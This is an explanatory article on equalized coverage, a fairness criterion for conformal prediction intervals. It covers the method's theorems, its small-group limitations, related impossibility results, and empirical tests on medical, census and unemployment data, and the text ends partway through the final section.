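# Equalized Coverage: Yaniv Romano and Co-authors on Honest Uncertainty and Fairness Across Groups

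## The case for equal coverage across groups

Equalized coverage is a fairness standard for predictions about people. It requires each prediction to come with a range of plausible outcomes, and the ranges to contain the true outcome equally often in every group that deserves protection from discrimination, such as women and men or people of different races. Romano, Barber and colleagues (2020) proposed the standard in *With Malice Towards None*, along with a method that meets it for any predictive model. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the article in April 2020 as *With Malice Toward None*.

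All four authors worked in university statistics departments. Yaniv Romano was then a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford University, advised by Emmanuel Candès, a professor of statistics and mathematics there. Chiara Sabatti was also at Stanford, in statistics and biomedical data science, and Rina Foygel Barber was at the University of Chicago. Romano is now an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the Technion in Haifa, Israel. In the abstract of a lecture at the Technion (*Yaniv Romano*, 2020), Romano described using algorithms in high-stakes decisions as "exciting yet alarming" and presented the group's tools as a way to treat individuals equitably.

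### Intervals, coverage and groups

One of the authors' examples is a college admissions office that wants to predict the grade point average (GPA) each applicant would have after two years of study, using school grades, test scores, intended major and similar information. Suppose a model predicts 3.62. Candès's lecture slides, *Conformal Prediction in 2020*, show this number followed by a plus-or-minus sign and a question mark. Without knowing the size of the likely error, an admissions officer cannot tell whether 3.62 differs meaningfully from 3.4.

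A prediction interval replaces the single number with a range, say 3.3 to 3.9, that should contain the unknown outcome. Coverage is how often such intervals contain it. If the office issues 1,000 intervals with 90% coverage, about 900 students will have a GPA inside their interval. When the outcome is a category, such as a medical diagnosis, the equivalent is a prediction set, a list of labels that should include the true one.

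Coverage of 90% for the whole population can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 80% of applicants belong to one group and 20% to another, and the intervals contain the true GPA for 92.5% of the larger group but only 80% of the smaller. The average, which statisticians call marginal coverage, is still exactly 90%. An officer who relied on it would be wrong about the smaller group twice as often as expected and would have no way of noticing.

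Equalized coverage closes that gap by applying the requirement within each group. In the authors' notation, *X* stands for what the office knows about a student, *A* for the protected attribute (the characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups), *Y* for the true outcome and *C* for the interval. The condition is

P{*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*, *A*) | *A* = *a*} ≥ 1 − α for every group *a*,

where 1 − α is the level the user has chosen, for example 90%. Strictly, this is a floor, so coverage could be 90% in one group and higher in another, but under mild conditions the authors' method also keeps coverage from rising far above the chosen level.

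The method builds on conformal prediction, which turns any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed coverage. The analyst measures the model's errors on calibration data kept out of training, then adjusts the intervals until they are wide enough to contain the required share of outcomes. Romano and colleagues do this separately for each group.

### From conflicting fairness measures to equal information

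Predictive systems often perform differently for different groups. Romano and colleagues cite COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts may use to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Researchers have responded with many mathematical definitions of fairness, most of which require some statistic to be equal across groups. The statistic might be the share of deserving parole candidates whom the system wrongly marks as undeserving, or the share of loan applicants who receive a favourable prediction.

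Romano and colleagues object that it is usually unclear how to use a limited sample to build an algorithm that satisfies such a fairness definition, especially when the outcome is a number. They also point out that the definitions conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proves that no method can satisfy three common fairness conditions at once, except in highly constrained special cases.

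A hypothetical example shows how such conflicts arise. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a tool flags 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20% of the 50 who would not have reoffended. In the second group it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 80 who would not have reoffended. People who would not reoffend are therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to the first group. The gap would close if the groups reoffended at the same rate, or if the tool never flagged anyone wrongly.

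Not every definition of fairness can hold at once, and the right choice among them depends on context. For example, Tay-Sachs, an inherited disease, is about 100 times more common in infants of Ashkenazi Jewish ancestry than in other infants. A good model would probably detect a smaller share of the affected infants among the others, and forcing equal detection rates would conflict with accurate predictions for each group.

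Romano and co-authors give the most importance to a complaint by Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. Corbett-Davies and Goel argued that two popular requirements, hiding protected attributes from the algorithm and equalizing its error rates, can harm the groups they are meant to protect. A third requirement, calibration, means that among people with the same risk score, the outcome occurs at the same rate in every group. They considered calibration generally desirable but found that it does little to guarantee equitable decisions.

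Following the same source, Romano and colleagues separate the estimate of risk from the decision about what to do. Even if a defendant is correctly found to have a 20% chance of committing a violent crime if released, the decision to release them depends on how a society weighs liberty against safety. On this view, the statistician's task is to give the decision maker the best available information, with an honest account of its limits that is equally reliable for everyone. Candès described the attitude behind this view as "Our job is to empower the user, not to play God," and acknowledged in the slides that the view runs "somewhat against current thinking" in research on algorithmic fairness.

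Equal coverage requires a statistic to be equal across groups, as do the measures that Romano and colleagues criticize. Its advantages over them are practical. An analyst can achieve it with a limited sample, any model and numerical outcomes, without distorting the model's underlying predictions. Deciding which groups count and why coverage is the quantity to equalize still requires value judgements. Romano and colleagues also assume that decision makers who receive equally reliable intervals will treat people more equitably, but they do not test this.

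### What must hold and what is merely desirable

Romano and colleagues argue that coverage should be equal across groups even though other things, such as the length of the intervals, may differ. They distinguish properties that a procedure must have from those that are only desirable, and they use hypothesis testing as an analogy. A researcher testing a new drug first limits the chance of a false positive, which would mean declaring a useless drug effective. The researcher then chooses, among the tests that respect this limit, the one with the most power, meaning the best chance of detecting a drug that works, and would not give up the limit to gain more power.

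Coverage is analogous to the limit on false positives in hypothesis testing, and short intervals are analogous to power. An admissions office that announces 90% intervals must achieve 90% coverage in every group. It should then look for the model that gives the shortest intervals, and weigh the drawbacks of equal length across groups before requiring it. The authors acknowledge that a different guarantee may matter more in other settings. In parole decisions, the worst error may be to deny freedom to someone who deserves it, and the rule would then be to keep the probability of that error below a threshold in each group.

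This sets the authors apart from supporters of equalized odds, a criterion that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced in 2016. For yes-or-no predictions, equalized odds requires both kinds of error to be equally common across groups. In every group, for example, a lender must turn down the same share of people who would repay a loan and approve the same share of people who would default. When a model is more accurate for one group, an analyst can satisfy the criterion only by changing the predictions for at least one group. Romano and colleagues object that this may be far from desirable and "would not treat individuals equitably". Their own approach guarantees the same coverage for every group and lets the width of the prediction intervals differ.

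The analogy establishes an order of priorities, but it cannot show which property should come first. A critic who thinks that equally precise information matters most could use the same two-tier scheme but put equal length first. Romano, Barber and colleagues took some time to settle this themselves. In a 2019 preprint of the article, they suggested that one might regard intervals with equal coverage and equal length as "a landmark of truly 'fair' treatment". By March 2020 they had removed that line, added the argument from hypothesis testing, and cautioned readers against assuming that a fair procedure must produce intervals of equal length.

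Romano and his co-authors also declined to compare equalized coverage with other measures of fairness. They wrote that a proper comparison would need much more space and "would benefit from the inclusion of multiple voices". This is a modest position, but it leaves a gap in their case, because the paper lists the faults of other measures without judging equalized coverage by the same standards.

### Two objections the authors foresaw

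Romano and his co-authors argue that when one group gets longer intervals, the difference is information the decision maker ought to have. This is their reply to the objection that longer intervals for one group are themselves unfair. A model may be less precise for a group because few of its members are in the training data, or because past researchers chose to measure characteristics that predict well for other groups. Genetic tests of disease risk, for example, are less precise for people who are not of European descent because the tests' makers have relied mainly on samples from people who are. A longer interval exposes the problem, and the remedy is a larger and more diverse sample, better measurements or a better model.

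Sometimes the difference in interval lengths can't be remedied. Privacy or cost may rule out a large enough sample of a small minority, or outcomes may simply vary more in one group than in another. An analyst could still equalize the lengths by padding the shorter intervals, but this would make them less precise without improving precision for the other group. The authors think data analysts should make any such choice together with users and policymakers.

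The strength of this reply depends on how people respond to a long interval. Romano and colleagues say only that it may "possibly" motivate decision makers to act. An admissions officer might ask for better data, but might also pass over applicants whose prospects look uncertain. Reporting the uncertainty honestly would then hurt the group that the model already serves badly.

The other objection is that the method requires information about each person's protected attribute, which the law sometimes forbids decision makers to know or use. The authors argue that withholding this information does not prevent discrimination, because other characteristics can stand in for the attribute, as a postcode can for race. Withholding it can also cause harm. In an example they take from Corbett-Davies and Goel, women are usually less likely to become violent later than men with similar criminal records,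 so a risk score that ignores sex overstates the danger women pose and encourages harsher treatment of them. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, have adopted separate tools for women and men for this reason. The authors also note that doctors routinely use race in diagnosis and prescription, although it may stop being useful once researchers understand the molecular causes of disease.

In the supplement to *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (2020), Romano, Bates and Candès illustrate the same point with a simulation. They created a population with a 90% majority and a 10% minority, in which two characteristics predicted the outcome with different weights in each group but did not reveal group membership. A neural network trained without group membership had a typical error of 1.02 for the majority and 1.66 for the minority. When group membership was included,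 the errors fell to 1.01 and 1.18, so almost all of the benefit went to the minority. Because they designed the population to have this property, the example shows that leaving out group membership can make predictions less accurate, but not how often it does.

Romano and colleagues concede that their method works only when the protected attribute is recorded, and they leave other cases to future research. Their argument is about equity, so a lender or employer legally barred from using race would still need to find out whether it may set interval widths by race.

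### Romano's later work

In the 2020 article the four authors noted that an analyst who guarantees equal coverage can still favour models that do well on other measures of fairness. Later that year Romano, Bates and Candès did so by combining equal coverage with equalized odds, a criterion that the four authors had not endorsed in the earlier article.

Their training method gives each person in the training data an artificial group label, drawn at random with the same probabilities that the real labels have among people with the same outcome. The draw doesn't depend on the model's prediction, so the artificial labels satisfy equalized odds by construction. A second network learns to distinguish the real labels from the artificial ones using predictions and outcomes. The main model is penalized when the second network succeeds, which pushes it towards predictions that satisfy equalized odds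 for the real labels too.

The penalty can greatly reduce accuracy for the majority. In another simulated population with a 90% majority, an ordinary linear model had a typical error of 1.79 for the majority and 5.48 for the minority. With the penalty, the errors became 3.41 and 3.31, and the error over the whole population rose from 2.40 to 3.40. The three authors drew attention to this loss of accuracy and warned that strictly insisting on equalized odds may force analysts "to intentionally destroy information". They added that for numerical outcomes, and for outcomes with more than two categories, nobody knows how to certify that a model exactly satisfies the criterion.

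Equalized coverage eases both problems. The analyst can push the model towards equalized odds as far as seems worthwhile, then issue intervals or sets with guaranteed coverage in each group, which makes any remaining difference in precision visible. Romano and his co-authors tried this on about 13,000 nursery school applications, with the family's financial standing as the protected attribute. Every model they tested reached 90% coverage in both groups. Among the models that roughly satisfied equalized odds, a neural network trained with their penalty gave the smallest, and so most informative, sets. They called the combination attractive for high-stakes uses, but worried that researchers would accept an algorithm labelled "fair" without enough scrutiny.

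Since then Romano has made fairness part of a broader programme on the reliability of machine learning. In 2024 the European Research Council awarded Romano a Starting Grant for a project called SafetyBounds. The grant was one of 494 that year, and the success rate was 11%, according to the Technion. The project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, is titled *Solving the black box effect problem for machine learning*. In it, Romano says the goal is to put error bounds on predictions and so communicate "what can be honestly inferred from data". The entry lists biased outcomes as one concern, along with scarce or faulty training data and conditions that change after a model goes into use.

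Romano (2025) still asked for valid measures of uncertainty "regardless of age, race, ethnicity" in the May 2025 slides *Statistics-Powered Safe ML*. Romano also noted a problem already present in the 2020 article, which is that smaller groups have less data for calibration, so their results are less informative. Romano proposed supplementing scarce real data with synthetic data from a generative model, and one demonstration paired 15 real images with 1,000 synthetic ones. According to the slides, coverage stays valid however poor the synthetic data are, but the gain in precision depends on their quality.

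## What the theorems guarantee and what they rule out

Romano and colleagues' method, group-conditional conformalized quantile regression, meets its coverage target for any model because the proof depends only on how a new case ranks among old ones. Its two main parts come from earlier work. In 2003, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues described separate calibration for each category of cases, under the name Mondrian, and in 2019 Romano, Patterson and Candès combined conformal prediction with quantile regression.

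### How the algorithm builds an interval

A quantile is a cut-off with a given share of outcomes below it. If 5% of a certain kind of student end up with a GPA under 2.9, then 2.9 is the 5% quantile for those students. Quantile regression trains a model to estimate such cut-offs from a person's characteristics. For a 90% interval, the analyst can estimate the 5% and 95% quantiles and take the space between them as a first guess. The guess is wider for people whose outcomes are harder to predict, but it may contain far more or far fewer than 90% of true outcomes. The remaining steps correct it:

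1. Split the past cases at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the lower and upper quantile models on the training set, either on everyone together or on each group separately.
3. For each calibration case in the new person's group, compute a conformity score, max(lower − *Y*, *Y* − upper), where *Y* is the true outcome.
4. Sort the group's *m* scores and take the one at the (1 − α)(1 + 1/*m*) quantile. This is the *k*-th smallest, where *k* is (1 − α)(*m* + 1) rounded up. Call it *Q*.
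5. Lower the bottom of the new person's interval by *Q* and raise the top by *Q*.

The score is the distance from the true outcome to the nearer end of the first guess, with a minus sign if the outcome lies inside. Suppose the first guess for a past student was 3.3 to 3.9. A true GPA of 3.1 gives a score of 0.2, and a true GPA of 3.8 gives −0.1. If *Q* is 0.05, a new student with the same first guess gets the interval 3.25 to 3.95. If the first guesses were too wide for this group, *Q* is negative and the interval shrinks.

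### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that the order of the cases, including the new one, carries no information. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. Under this assumption, the intervals achieve equalized coverage, containing the true outcome with a probability of at least 1 − α in every group. If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(*m* + 1).

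To see why, suppose that all the scores in one group differ. The quantile models come from the training set alone, so the same fixed rule scores the *m* calibration cases and the new person. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the *m* + 1 places in the ranking. It is at most *Q* exactly when it is among the *k* lowest, which has probability *k*/(*m* + 1). Rounding up adds less than 1 to *k*, which gives both bounds. The true outcome lies in the adjusted interval exactly when the score is at most *Q*, because both mean that lower − *Y* and *Y* − upper are at most *Q*. Ties can only raise coverage, so the lower bound holds even when scores tie.

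The ranking step is Lemma 1 in the March 2020 manuscript, which misprints 1 − α as α in both bounds. The lemma should say that the new score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α and, if the scores are distinct, at most 1 − α + 1/(*m* + 1). The proof of Theorem 1 uses the correct version.

The proof does not depend on how good the model is. A poor model produces large scores, a large *Q* and long intervals, but coverage stays at the guaranteed level. The proof also works if the analyst replaces both quantile models with a single model that predicts the average outcome, although the intervals then have the same length for everyone in a group.

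Romano and colleagues add a version for skewed outcomes, where nearly all the misses might fall on one side of the interval. For example, an admissions office's 90% intervals might almost never overestimate students from one group but often underestimate them. This version sets a separate threshold for each end of the interval and limits the misses on each side to 5%. It needs more data because each end has to meet a 95% target.

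### Small groups and the luck of the draw

With 99 calibration cases in a group and a target of 90%, *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the 90th smallest score sets the threshold. By Theorem 1, coverage is then between 90% and 91%. With eight cases, *k* is 8.1 rounded up to 9, but there is no ninth score, so only an infinitely long interval guarantees 90% coverage. A finite interval requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases in the group, which is 9 for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. At the 90% target, the largest score sets the threshold in a group with 9 to 18 cases, so one unusual person determines how wide the intervals are for everybody else in the group.

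A second difficulty is that the probability in Theorem 1 averages over the draw of the calibration data as well as over new people. A college draws its calibration data once and may then apply the resulting threshold to thousands of applicants. If the draw contains unusually predictable students, the threshold is too low for all of them.

Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives exactly how much coverage varies for this reason. In the group with 99 calibration cases, the interval for the first new person contains the true outcome with probability 90/100. If it does, that person's score joins those at or below the threshold, and the probability for the next person rises to 91/101; otherwise it falls to 90/101. Each success makes further successes more likely because every interval depends on the same threshold. The long-run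 share of successes differs from one calibration draw to another. When scores have no ties, it follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

The general formula is Beta(*k*, *m* + 1 − *k*). With a 90% target, it gives the last column below for groups of different sizes. Average coverage is exactly 90% in every row.

| Calibration cases in the group | Score that sets the threshold | Upper bound in Theorem 1 | Standard deviation of realized coverage |
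|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | largest | 100% | 9.0 points |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 95% | 6.5 points |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 91% | 3.0 points |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 90.1% | 0.9 points |

A group with nine calibration cases has a 13% chance of getting a threshold that covers fewer than 80% of its members. According to Marques F., keeping realized coverage within 5 points of 90%, with 95% probability, takes 128 calibration cases, and keeping it within 1 point takes 3,448. Each group needs that many cases of its own, so if a minority supplies 5% of the data, the full calibration set would need about 69,000 people to keep that group's coverage within 1 point.

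The claim to equal treatment is weaker because coverage is equal across groups only on average over possible calibration sets. A decision maker has just one such set, and the smaller group bears more of the risk that it is a bad one. A better calibration rule would not help much. Duchi shows in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* that the coverage error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data, and that no method of this general type has a better worst-case rate.

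### Individuals, subgroups and changing populations

Coverage of 90% for women is an average, so an individual woman's interval may have a higher or lower chance of being right. Coverage could be 99% for women with ordinary school records and 60% for those with unusual ones. Duchi restates a theorem of Vovk and others about methods that guarantee 90% coverage for every possible set of characteristics without assumptions about the data. If people's characteristics vary continuously, such a method would have to give infinitely long intervals at least 90% of the time. Almost nobody in the calibration data matches the new person exactly, so the data alone cannot exclude any outcome for that person.

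The guarantee also does not extend to subgroups that the analyst did not list. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model serves white women and black men badly, but the problem does not show up when people are grouped by race or sex alone. Suppose the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, and that coverage is 80% for white women and black men and 100% for the other two. Coverage is then exactly 90% for women, men, black people and white people.

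An analyst could treat every combination of attributes as its own group, but five attributes with three values each make 243 groups, so 5,000 calibration cases would leave about 20 per group. Zhou and Sesia (2024), in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, let the data choose which groups to protect. For each new person, their method finds the attribute containing the group for which the ordinary prediction sets most often omit the true label. If that group's miss rate is significantly above the target, the method recalibrates on people who share the new person's value of that attribute and adds the resulting labels to the ordinary set.

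Choosing a group and calibrating on the same data could bias the result. Zhou and Sesia therefore repeat the choice for every label the new person might have, and merge the resulting prediction sets. They prove that coverage is at least 1 − α within the chosen group, but acknowledge that they cannot guarantee it for all sensitive groups. Xu and colleagues extend the search to combinations of characteristics that a neural network learns to identify.

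Theorem 1's guarantee also fails if new cases stop resembling old ones. It depends only on comparisons within a group, so it still holds if a college starts to attract twice as many applicants from a minority, provided that the new applicants resemble the earlier ones from that minority. A change in how generously professors grade would break it. In the admissions example, the intervals may be wrong for applicants even before anything changes, because they are calibrated on admitted students, the only ones whose GPAs the college observes, and these students are not a random sample of applicants.

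Another limitation is that the algorithm must know the new person's group. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using one threshold for everyone. The user chooses a fairness notion, such as equal opportunity or demographic parity, and the largest acceptable gap in coverage between groups. The algorithm then finds the lowest threshold that keeps the gap within this limit and is no lower than the ordinary threshold. The calibration data must still record group membership, but a lender would not have to ask a new applicant about race. The drawback is larger prediction sets, since the search can only raise the threshold.

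### Equal coverage among people with the same outcome

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression*, object that coverage can be equal for women and men overall but unequal for low-paid women and low-paid men, a pattern they also find in census data. They propose equal opportunity of coverage, which requires equal coverage across groups among people with the same true outcome and still requires coverage for the whole population to reach the target.

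They then prove that this standard and equalized coverage cannot both hold if outcomes depend on the group and coverage depends on the outcome. Outcomes depend on the group when, for example, women and men have different distributions of pay. Wang and colleagues consider it normal for coverage to depend on the outcome, because extreme outcomes are hard to predict and covering them as often as ordinary ones would require very wide intervals.

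The reasoning is simplest with two outcomes. Suppose that prediction sets contain the truth for 95% of people who repay a loan and 70% of people who default, whatever their group. In a group where 10% default, overall coverage is 92.5%. In a group where 30% default, it is 87.5%. Each group's coverage is an average of the same two coverage rates, weighted by the shares of the group that repay and default. Two groups can therefore have equal coverage only if they have the same default rate or if the two coverage rates are equal, and the theorem's conditions exclude both.

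The proof fails when there are three or more possible outcomes, which matters because the theorem is meant for numerical outcomes such as pay. For example, coverage in both groups could be 80% for people with low pay, 90% for those with middling pay and 100% for those with high pay. One group could be 20% low-paid, 60% middle and 20% high-paid, and the other 40%, 20% and 40%. Both of the theorem's conditions then hold, yet overall coverage is 90% in each group. The two standards are compatible here because the second group's extra low-paid members lower its coverage by as much as its extra high-paid members raise it.

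Real data would rarely balance like this by accident, so a conflict is still the normal case, but an analyst might be able to arrange the balance. Wang and colleagues' method divides outcomes into bins and sets a coverage rate for each bin, the same for every group, choosing the rates to make intervals short. With ten bins and two groups, an analyst could often choose rates that also equalize overall coverage, though the intervals would be somewhat longer. Wang and colleagues' theorem therefore identifies a real tension, but it does not prove that the conflict is unavoidable for numerical outcomes.

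### Equal coverage or equal size

In *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) first analyze pooled calibration, which sets a single threshold from everyone's scores. They prove that the groups' deviations from the target coverage, weighted by population share, add up to zero as long as the distribution of scores has no jump at the threshold. They call this a conservation law. In the earlier admissions example, the target is 90%, and coverage is 92.5% for four fifths of applicants and 80% for the rest. The larger group contributes 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points and the smaller contributes 0.2 × (−10) = −2 points.

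The proof uses only the fact that overall coverage is the weighted average of the groups' coverage, so if the average is on target, the groups' weighted deviations must cancel. A small excess for a majority can therefore balance a large shortfall for a minority. A further theorem sets a minimum size for the deviations, and collecting more calibration data does not remove them. The minimum is larger when the groups' ideal thresholds differ more and when their scores lie more densely between those thresholds and the pooled one.

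Group-wise calibration removes differences in coverage between groups, but Gao and colleagues show that differences tend to reappear in the size of the prediction sets. Equalized coverage therefore conflicts with equalized set size, the requirement that sets have the same average size in every group. Experiments on human decision makers give some support to equalized set size.

One of their theorems gives conditions under which equal coverage forces one group to have larger sets than another, on average. It assumes that scores are continuous and that raising a group's threshold never makes its sets smaller. It also assumes that some group needs a threshold at least as high as a reference group's, and would have larger sets even if both used the reference group's threshold. Suppose that at this common threshold the reference group's sets contain 2.0 labels on average and the other group's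 contain 2.4. The second group needs the same threshold or a higher one to reach 90% coverage, so its sets will still average at least 0.4 more labels than the reference group's.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If the group that needs the higher threshold had smaller sets at the common one, raising its threshold might make the two sizes equal. Romano and colleagues' intervals show how narrow this exception is. Their average length in a group is the average width of the first guess plus 2*Q*. Two groups therefore have equal average lengths only if the difference in the average widths of their first guesses exactly offsets twice the difference in their *Q*s, and nothing in the method pushes towards that.

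In the converse theorem, the groups' average set sizes are made equal. Suppose that at 90% coverage one group's sets average 2 labels and another's average 3, and a regulator requires 2.5 for both. The first group's threshold must rise, which raises its coverage above 90%, and the second group's must fall, which lowers its coverage below 90%. The proof assumes that each group has scores throughout the range its threshold crosses, so that coverage changes, and that set size does not change too abruptly as the threshold moves. The minimum change in coverage depends on how fast coverage and set size change with the threshold. If each one-label change in average set size changes coverage by at least 4 points, the half-label changes in this example leave the first group at 92% or more and the second at 88% or less.

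The common size must lie strictly between the two groups' original sizes. If the regulator required 3 labels for both, the second group's coverage would stay at 90% and the first group's would rise above 90%. Coverage would be unequal, but both groups would satisfy Romano and colleagues' condition, which sets only a minimum. The theorems therefore allow padding the smaller sets, which Romano and colleagues were reluctant to recommend.

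### Comparison with the theorems on risk scores

Gao and colleagues present their result as the prediction-set counterpart of the impossibility theorems for risk scores by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan and by Alexandra Chouldechova. Chouldechova starts from an identity that holds for any tool that flags people as high-risk. The odds that a flagged person will reoffend equal the odds for the whole group multiplied by the ratio of the tool's true positive rate to its false positive rate.

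In the earlier example, flagged people had 4 to 1 odds of reoffending in both groups of defendants. The odds for the whole group were 1 to 1 in the first and 1 to 4 in the second, so by the identity, the ratio of the two rates had to be 4 in the first and 16 in the second. When groups reoffend at different rates, any imperfect tool must therefore differ between them in the odds for flagged people or in at least one of the two rates.

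Wang and colleagues' theorem is close to these older results. It also depends on groups having different outcomes, and its proof for two outcomes uses similar arithmetic. The conflict that Gao and colleagues describe arises instead because the model's errors are distributed differently across groups. This conflict could occur even if two groups had identical outcomes, if the model predicted one group better than the other.

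The older theorems are also more complete. Kleinberg and his co-authors showed that their three conditions are compatible only when groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Gao and colleagues give sufficient conditions for a conflict, but they don't list every case in which equal coverage and equal size can coexist. Their bounds also shrink towards zero as the groups become more alike, so how much analysts have to sacrifice depends on the model and the population, and they have to measure it.

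## What measurements on recorded data show

Romano and colleagues tested equalized coverage on one data set, a 2016 US government survey of medical care. Intervals calibrated without regard to race covered too few white people and too many non-white people, and calibrating each group separately corrected both errors. Other researchers have since made similar measurements on pay, unemployment, drug doses and photographs. In several of these, calibrating all groups together gave at least one group too little coverage, but the group affected and the size of the gap depended on the data and the model.

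### Medical use by race

The Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data cover 15,656 people, of whom 9,640 are non-white and 6,016 white. Neural networks used 139 features, including age, poverty status, health and type of insurance, to predict a score that reflects how often a person visited a doctor or hospital. Because the scores are highly skewed, the networks predicted the logarithm of one plus the score.

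Romano and co-authors first examined the errors of a network that predicts a single number. Actual use was at or below the prediction for 51% of non-white people and 45% of white people, which they interpreted as a bias towards predicting higher use for non-white people. The errors were also more spread out for white people, with the middle 90% running from −1.25 to 1.83, compared with −1.04 to 1.59 for non-white people. These ranges have almost the same midpoint, so a single interval length fails here mainly because white people's medical use is harder to predict.

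Romano and his co-authors then compared six ways of building 90% intervals, averaging the results over 40 random splits of the data. Mean-based intervals extend a fixed distance above and below a single prediction, while quantile-based intervals start from quantile regression.

| Intervals | Calibration | Models | Coverage, non-white | Coverage, white | Length, non-white | Length, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
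| Mean-based | Pooled | One for everyone | 92.0% | 87.1% | 2.907 | 2.907 |
| Mean-based | Group-wise | One per group | 90.3% | 90.1% | 2.764 | 3.182 |
| Mean-based | Group-wise | One for everyone | 90.4% | 90.2% | 2.738 | 3.150 |
| Quantile-based | Pooled | One for everyone | 90.5% | 89.4% | 2.530 | 3.081 |
| Quantile-based | Group-wise | One per group | 90.4% | 90.0% | 2.567 | 3.203 |
| Quantile-based | Group-wise | One for everyone | 90.2% | 90.1% | 2.527 | 3.102 |

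With pooled mean-based intervals, the miss rate was 12.9% for white people and 8.0% for non-white people. Overall coverage was 90.1% because the two groups' deviations from the 90% target nearly cancel. Non-white people contribute 0.616 × 2.0 = 1.2 points of excess coverage, and white people contribute 0.384 × 2.9 = 1.1 points of shortfall.

Calibrating the quantile-based intervals separately for each group, with one model for everyone, brought coverage to 90.2% and 90.1% in the two groups. White people's intervals were 23% longer on average, but the logarithmic scale makes this difference look smaller than it is. If an interval of average length starts at a score of 1, it ends at about 24 for a non-white person and about 43 for a white person. Both ranges are wide, so a health planner could learn little about one patient even from an interval with accurate coverage.

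Equalized coverage protects whichever group the model predicts badly, even if that group does not suffer discrimination, as with the white group here. In other data, the undercovered groups do suffer discrimination. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, a 2026 evaluation of models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, found that pooled conformal intervals covered 89.8% of patients in its larger cohort. Coverage was below 90% in every group likely to include Black patients, and only 60–69% in the smallest groups. In the smaller cohort, coverage was 87.8% for Black patients and 100% for Asian patients. The evaluation also tested 90% intervals based on how much five neural networks disagreed. These performed far worse than the conformal intervals, covering only 24.9% of patients in the larger cohort.

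Pooled quantile regression came close to equal coverage in the medical survey, though it does not guarantee it. Its initial intervals are already wider for people whose outcomes are hard to predict, so one correction suits both groups fairly well. Calibrating each group separately adds the guarantee, and it raised the average interval length over everyone only from 2.742 to 2.748. It also changed coverage little, so an analyst with a good quantile model might see group-wise calibration mainly as a safeguard.

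Training one model on everyone gave shorter intervals than training a separate model for each group. With quantile regression, separate models made the intervals 1.6% longer for non-white people and 3.3% longer for white people, who were the smaller group and so had less data to learn from. This supports the paper's advice to train on all groups together and separate them only for calibration, although one data set cannot show that the advice holds generally.

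### Women and men with similar incomes

Wang and colleagues tested their objection to equalized coverage on the Adult data set, which records salaries from a US census. They divided people into 20 income bins of equal size, measured the difference in coverage between women and men in each bin, and averaged the differences. They repeated this over 100 random splits.

Pooled quantile regression already covered 90.0% of men and 89.9% of women, so group-wise calibration had almost nothing to correct. The average gap within bins was 5.01 points with pooling and 4.97 with group-wise calibration, and the average interval was about $94,000 wide in both cases. Among the lowest-paid tenth, group-wise intervals contained the true salary for about 65% of men and 55% of women. The ten-point difference between the sexes is serious, but comparing women with men does not reveal that both figures are also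 far below 90%.

Wang and colleagues' own method, which sets a coverage rate for each income bin, cut the average gap to 3.05 points and made intervals 2% narrower than group-wise calibration did. Some of its intervals have holes in them. Filling the holes made the intervals about as wide as those from group-wise calibration, with a gap of 2.90 points. Two rival methods also reduced the gap but widened the intervals, by 70% for the one that aims for the same high coverage in every income bin and by 57% for the one that gives women's and men's intervals the same distribution of endpoints.

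The conflict with equalized coverage was clearer on the medical survey. Wang and colleagues' method reduced the average gap among people with similar medical use from 6.5 points to 4.0, and its intervals were 28% narrower than those from group-wise calibration. But it covered 92.7% of white people and 88.5% of non-white people, while group-wise calibration covered 89.9% of each group.

Groups can also be divided by attributes other than income. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) raises the same concern about women and men within an occupation. It adds that the mix of people in a group can distort comparisons of set size. For example, women might receive larger sets than men on average only because more of them work in occupations that are hard to classify.

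Calibrating finer groups separately can make coverage less even, as *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) found for 12 combinations of race and education. With pooled calibration, coverage ranged from 86.7% for black people with a college degree to 92.3% for people of Asian or other race with some college education. Group-wise calibration raised the first figure to 92.5%, but also raised coverage in groups that already had too much, so the spread widened. An average excess of 2.5 points is compatible with Theorem 1 only if a group has fewer than 40 calibration cases, scores tie, or the analysis weights people unequally, as this one did.

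### How 900 models treated job seekers

The choice of model can also determine which groups fall below the target coverage. In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) used German social security records to predict whether newly unemployed people would stay unemployed for more than a year. Employment agencies use such predictions to decide how much support to offer. The researchers built 900 pipelines by combining five types of model with different choices of training data, features and scaling. They trained the pipelines on records up to 2014, applied pooled calibration to 86,692 cases from 2015 and tested them on 89,710 cases from 2016.

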